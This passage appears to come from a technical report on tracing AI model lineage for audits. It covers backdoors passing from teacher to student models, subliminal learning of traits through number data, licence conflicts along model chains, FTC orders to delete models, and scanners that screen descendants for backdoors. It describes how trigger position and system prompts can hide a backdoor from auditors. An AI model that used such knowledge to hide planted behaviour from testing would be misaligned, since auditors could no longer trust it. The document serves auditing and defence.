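A score of 1 means that the model responds only to the exact trigger, and 0 means that it treats the trigger like any other odd string. These are the results when the trigger came at the end of the prompt:

| Family | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
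|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | 0.513 | 0.013 |

The Llama and Gemma students could learn nearly all of the backdoor from the 150 prompts, while the Qwen student needed the teacher. An investigator who traced the fault only to the teacher would miss other models trained on the same poisoned prompts and answers. The investigator could find those models only if the record also had an edge from the prompts to each model trained on them.

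A fault can also change as it passes from teacher to student. When the trigger had appeared at random positions, Gemma students still refused 79% of prompts containing it, but they also refused 26% of prompts containing the wrong strings, up from 14% for their teachers. When the trigger had appeared at the end, Gemma teachers responded to it anywhere in a prompt, but their students responded to it only at the end. A test that reproduces the fault in a teacher could therefore miss it in the student.

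### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which traits pass through data that seems unrelated to them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything besides a list of numbers. A student model then trains on the lists without seeing the instruction, yet it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

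Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student had the same base model, and largely failed to find it otherwise. Their mathematical explanation is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by a small list of changes, δ. For a given prompt, let g list how strongly the output depends on each weight. A student that still has the base weights gets the output wrong by about g · δ, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. One training step of size η then changes the student's weights by

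step = η (g · δ) g

To see whether the step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by δ in the same way:

step · δ = η (g · δ)²

A square is never negative, so training on a list of numbers can't move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. For example, if δ is (0.2, 0.1), g is (1, 1) and η is 0.5, both weights rise by 0.15 and the result is 0.045. A student with a different base has a different g, so its steps may not point towards the teacher. The argument holds only for small changes, and a student that moves closer overall may not pick up every trait.

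Later experiments show that the role of the base is less absolute than it had seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured its teacher's preferred animal more strongly than every comparison student whose teacher lacked that preference.

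| What teacher and student shared | Clear successes | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but it made a large difference in this experiment. When students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. Other results conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied misaligned behaviour instead of favourite animals. Transfer was highest when a model from the teacher's own family wrote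 the training examples, but it was still substantial when a different model wrote them.

The training method also affects subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect occurs only with adapters and disappears with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues have since corrected part of this claim. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when there was far more data.

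In Nief and colleagues' experiments, one student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only about 1% when it had a different one. An auditor who tested the model only with the second prompt would have approved it.

### Recording who wrote the data

Suppose the supplier of Clinic 7B adds synthetic letters written by another model, Writer 7B. An auditor can't rule out a hidden trait by reading the letters or checking the file's hash. The AI BOM needs to record which model wrote the letters and what that model was built from, not only that they are synthetic, because the risk is greater if Writer 7B also came from Base 7B.

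With those edges in the record, an auditor who discovers a problem in Writer 7B can run two implosions, one from the dataset of letters and one from Base 7B. Models that appear in both results were trained on the letters and share a base with the model that wrote them, so the auditor should test them first. The auditor should still check the others, because there is evidence of transfer between different models.

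### Licences along a chain

A model can inherit legal duties from a component even when it doesn't inherit the component's behaviour. A licence sets conditions on what people do with the material, such as distributing a modified copy, and these usually apply whether or not the copy still behaves like the original. Clinic 7B's supplier would still have to meet the conditions of Base 7B's licence even if fine-tuning removed every flaw that Clinic 7B had inherited. It is still unsettled whether a dataset's licence applies in the same way to models trained on the dataset.

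Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, looked for licence conflicts in a supply chain of 12,180 programs on GitHub, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. They described each licence by 23 terms, such as commercial use, and marked each term as something the user can, cannot or must do. A component's licence conflicts with that of the component it directly builds on if it allows something the earlier licence forbids, or drops something the earlier licence requires. For example, a model licensed for commercial use conflicts with a training dataset whose licence forbids it.

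Of 68,778 chains, 35,726 (52%) had at least one conflict. The most common pairs at each step were:

| Step | Most common conflict | Share of conflicts at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Program using a model | Program has no licence, model has Apache 2.0 | 23.5% |
| Model trained on a dataset | Model has Apache 2.0, dataset has no licence | 25.6% |
| Model made from another model | Descendant has Apache 2.0, ancestor has MIT | 14.3% |

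The 52% doesn't measure how many developers are breaking the law. Many of the conflicts come from missing licences or small differences between two permissive ones. There are about 17 chains for every model, so one badly labelled but popular model can account for many of the conflicts. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11, rejected 9 and hadn't answered the other 40. One confirmed case was a model for detecting attacks on AI systems. Its licence allowed commercial use, but the licence of its training data didn't. The developers have since fixed the conflict.

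*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) covers 908,449 models with declared links and flags 13.2% of them under a rule about carrying restrictive licence terms forward. In some groups, including Google's Gemma family, half of the direct descendants had no licence in their metadata, but that doesn't remove the duty to carry those terms forward.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators can impose a stronger duty. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, to delete data illegally collected from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order also covered any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. In January 2021, the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company, which had 90 days to delete the models it had developed using its customers' biometric data.

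The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company should be allowed to keep models that don't themselves contain the unlawful data. The Everalbum settlement used derivation rather than inclusion as its test, covering models "developed in whole or in part using" the data (quoted in Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). Because this definition sets no minimum share, the company doesn't have to measure how much the data influenced a model. It only has to find out whether there is a path from the data to the model, which an implosion can show.

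The wording doesn't clearly settle whether it covers models built indirectly from the unlawful data. If a company used one of the deleted models to generate training data for another, a regulator could argue that the company had developed the second model partly with the unlawful data too. The company would need a record of which model, if any, generated each dataset to know whether it had such a model.

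The FTC hasn't always required deletion. Google and Facebook kept their models in earlier cases, and Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. CyberScoop counted five cases requiring deletion by the time of two settlements with Amazon. One of those settlements required Amazon's Ring subsidiary to delete algorithms developed from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and litigants around the world then took up the idea.

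More recently, the FTC may have been moving away from it. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement didn't require anyone to delete data, according to Law360, a legal news service. Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, still deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai didn't say how many models it deleted or how long they had been in use, so outsiders can't check whether its search of its records, 12 years after it received the photos, was complete.

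### LAION-5B

Deletion is harder when the dataset and the models are public. LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed.

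Cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. The Stanford researchers recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless those models had safety measures. Runway, which had published it, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people already had copies and had made many models from it.

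An implosion from LAION-5B would return Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its recorded descendants. It wouldn't show what each model can generate, or whether a particular developer had downloaded the illegal images, since that depends on which part of LAION-5B they used and which links still worked that day. A regulator could use the results as they stand to decide which developers to question, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to use would still need to test it.

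### Implosion as a screening test

An implosion from a faulty ancestor can serve as a screening test, showing which descendants to examine more closely. Suppose a base model with a backdoor has 1,000 descendants. Publishers have declared the link for 60% of them, and the backdoor still works in 30% of them, regardless of whether the link was declared.

| | Backdoor works | Backdoor gone | Total |
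|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the query | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Not returned | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The query returns 600 models, of which 180 (30%) are faulty. It finds 60% of the 300 faulty models. If the problem were a licence condition that applied to every descendant, all 600 results would be correct and nobody would need to test the models' behaviour, but the query would still miss 400 descendants.

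For a backdoor, the auditor needs a second test on each of the 600. If the trigger is known, the simplest method is to try it repeatedly. If each try has a 7% chance of working, ten independent tries would miss the backdoor 48% of the time, but 50 would miss it only 3% of the time. The auditor should also vary the trigger's position and the system prompt, because results from Sumit and colleagues and from Nief and colleagues show that either can hide a fault.

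If the trigger is unknown, the auditor needs a scanner. One from Microsoft searches for poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this scanner detected 36 of 41 (87.8%) models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. At that detection rate, it would find 158 of the 180 faulty models and miss 22. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because a true rate as high as about 20% could produce no false alarms in 13 models.

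| False-alarm rate | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flagged models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 158 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 158 | 21 | 88% |
| 20% | 158 | 84 | 65% |

Even in the worst of these cases, the second test raises the share of flagged models that are faulty from 30% to 65%. But it can't find any of the 120 faulty models that the query missed, and it misses 22 of the 180 that the query found. The two steps together find 158 of the 300 faulty models, or 53%.

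A scanner may do worse on real descendants. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based test that initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A correction removed these false alarms, but many publishers train descendants of a popular base with different settings, so an auditor should expect more false alarms than in a test where every model was trained the same way.

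Some tests are also poorly suited to finding inherited faults. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and examine the largest changes, which correspond to newly learned behaviours. This works for a backdoor that the supplier of Clinic 7B added. A backdoor inherited from Base 7B would mostly cancel out because it would be in both sets of weights, so the auditor would need a clean model for comparison. Such tests also depend on knowing the base model, since this kind of backdoor detection gets worse without its weights (*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, 2026).

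To find the other 120 faulty models, the auditor has to look for undeclared descendants, for example by comparing weights. If the search found three quarters of the 400 missing models, the auditor could run the second test on about 90 of the 120 faulty ones.

The assumption of independence may also overstate how many faulty models the query finds, because publishers who don't declare a base model may be less careful about removing its faults. If the backdoor worked in 45% of the undeclared models and 20% of the declared ones, there would still be 300 faulty models, but the query would miss 180 of them.
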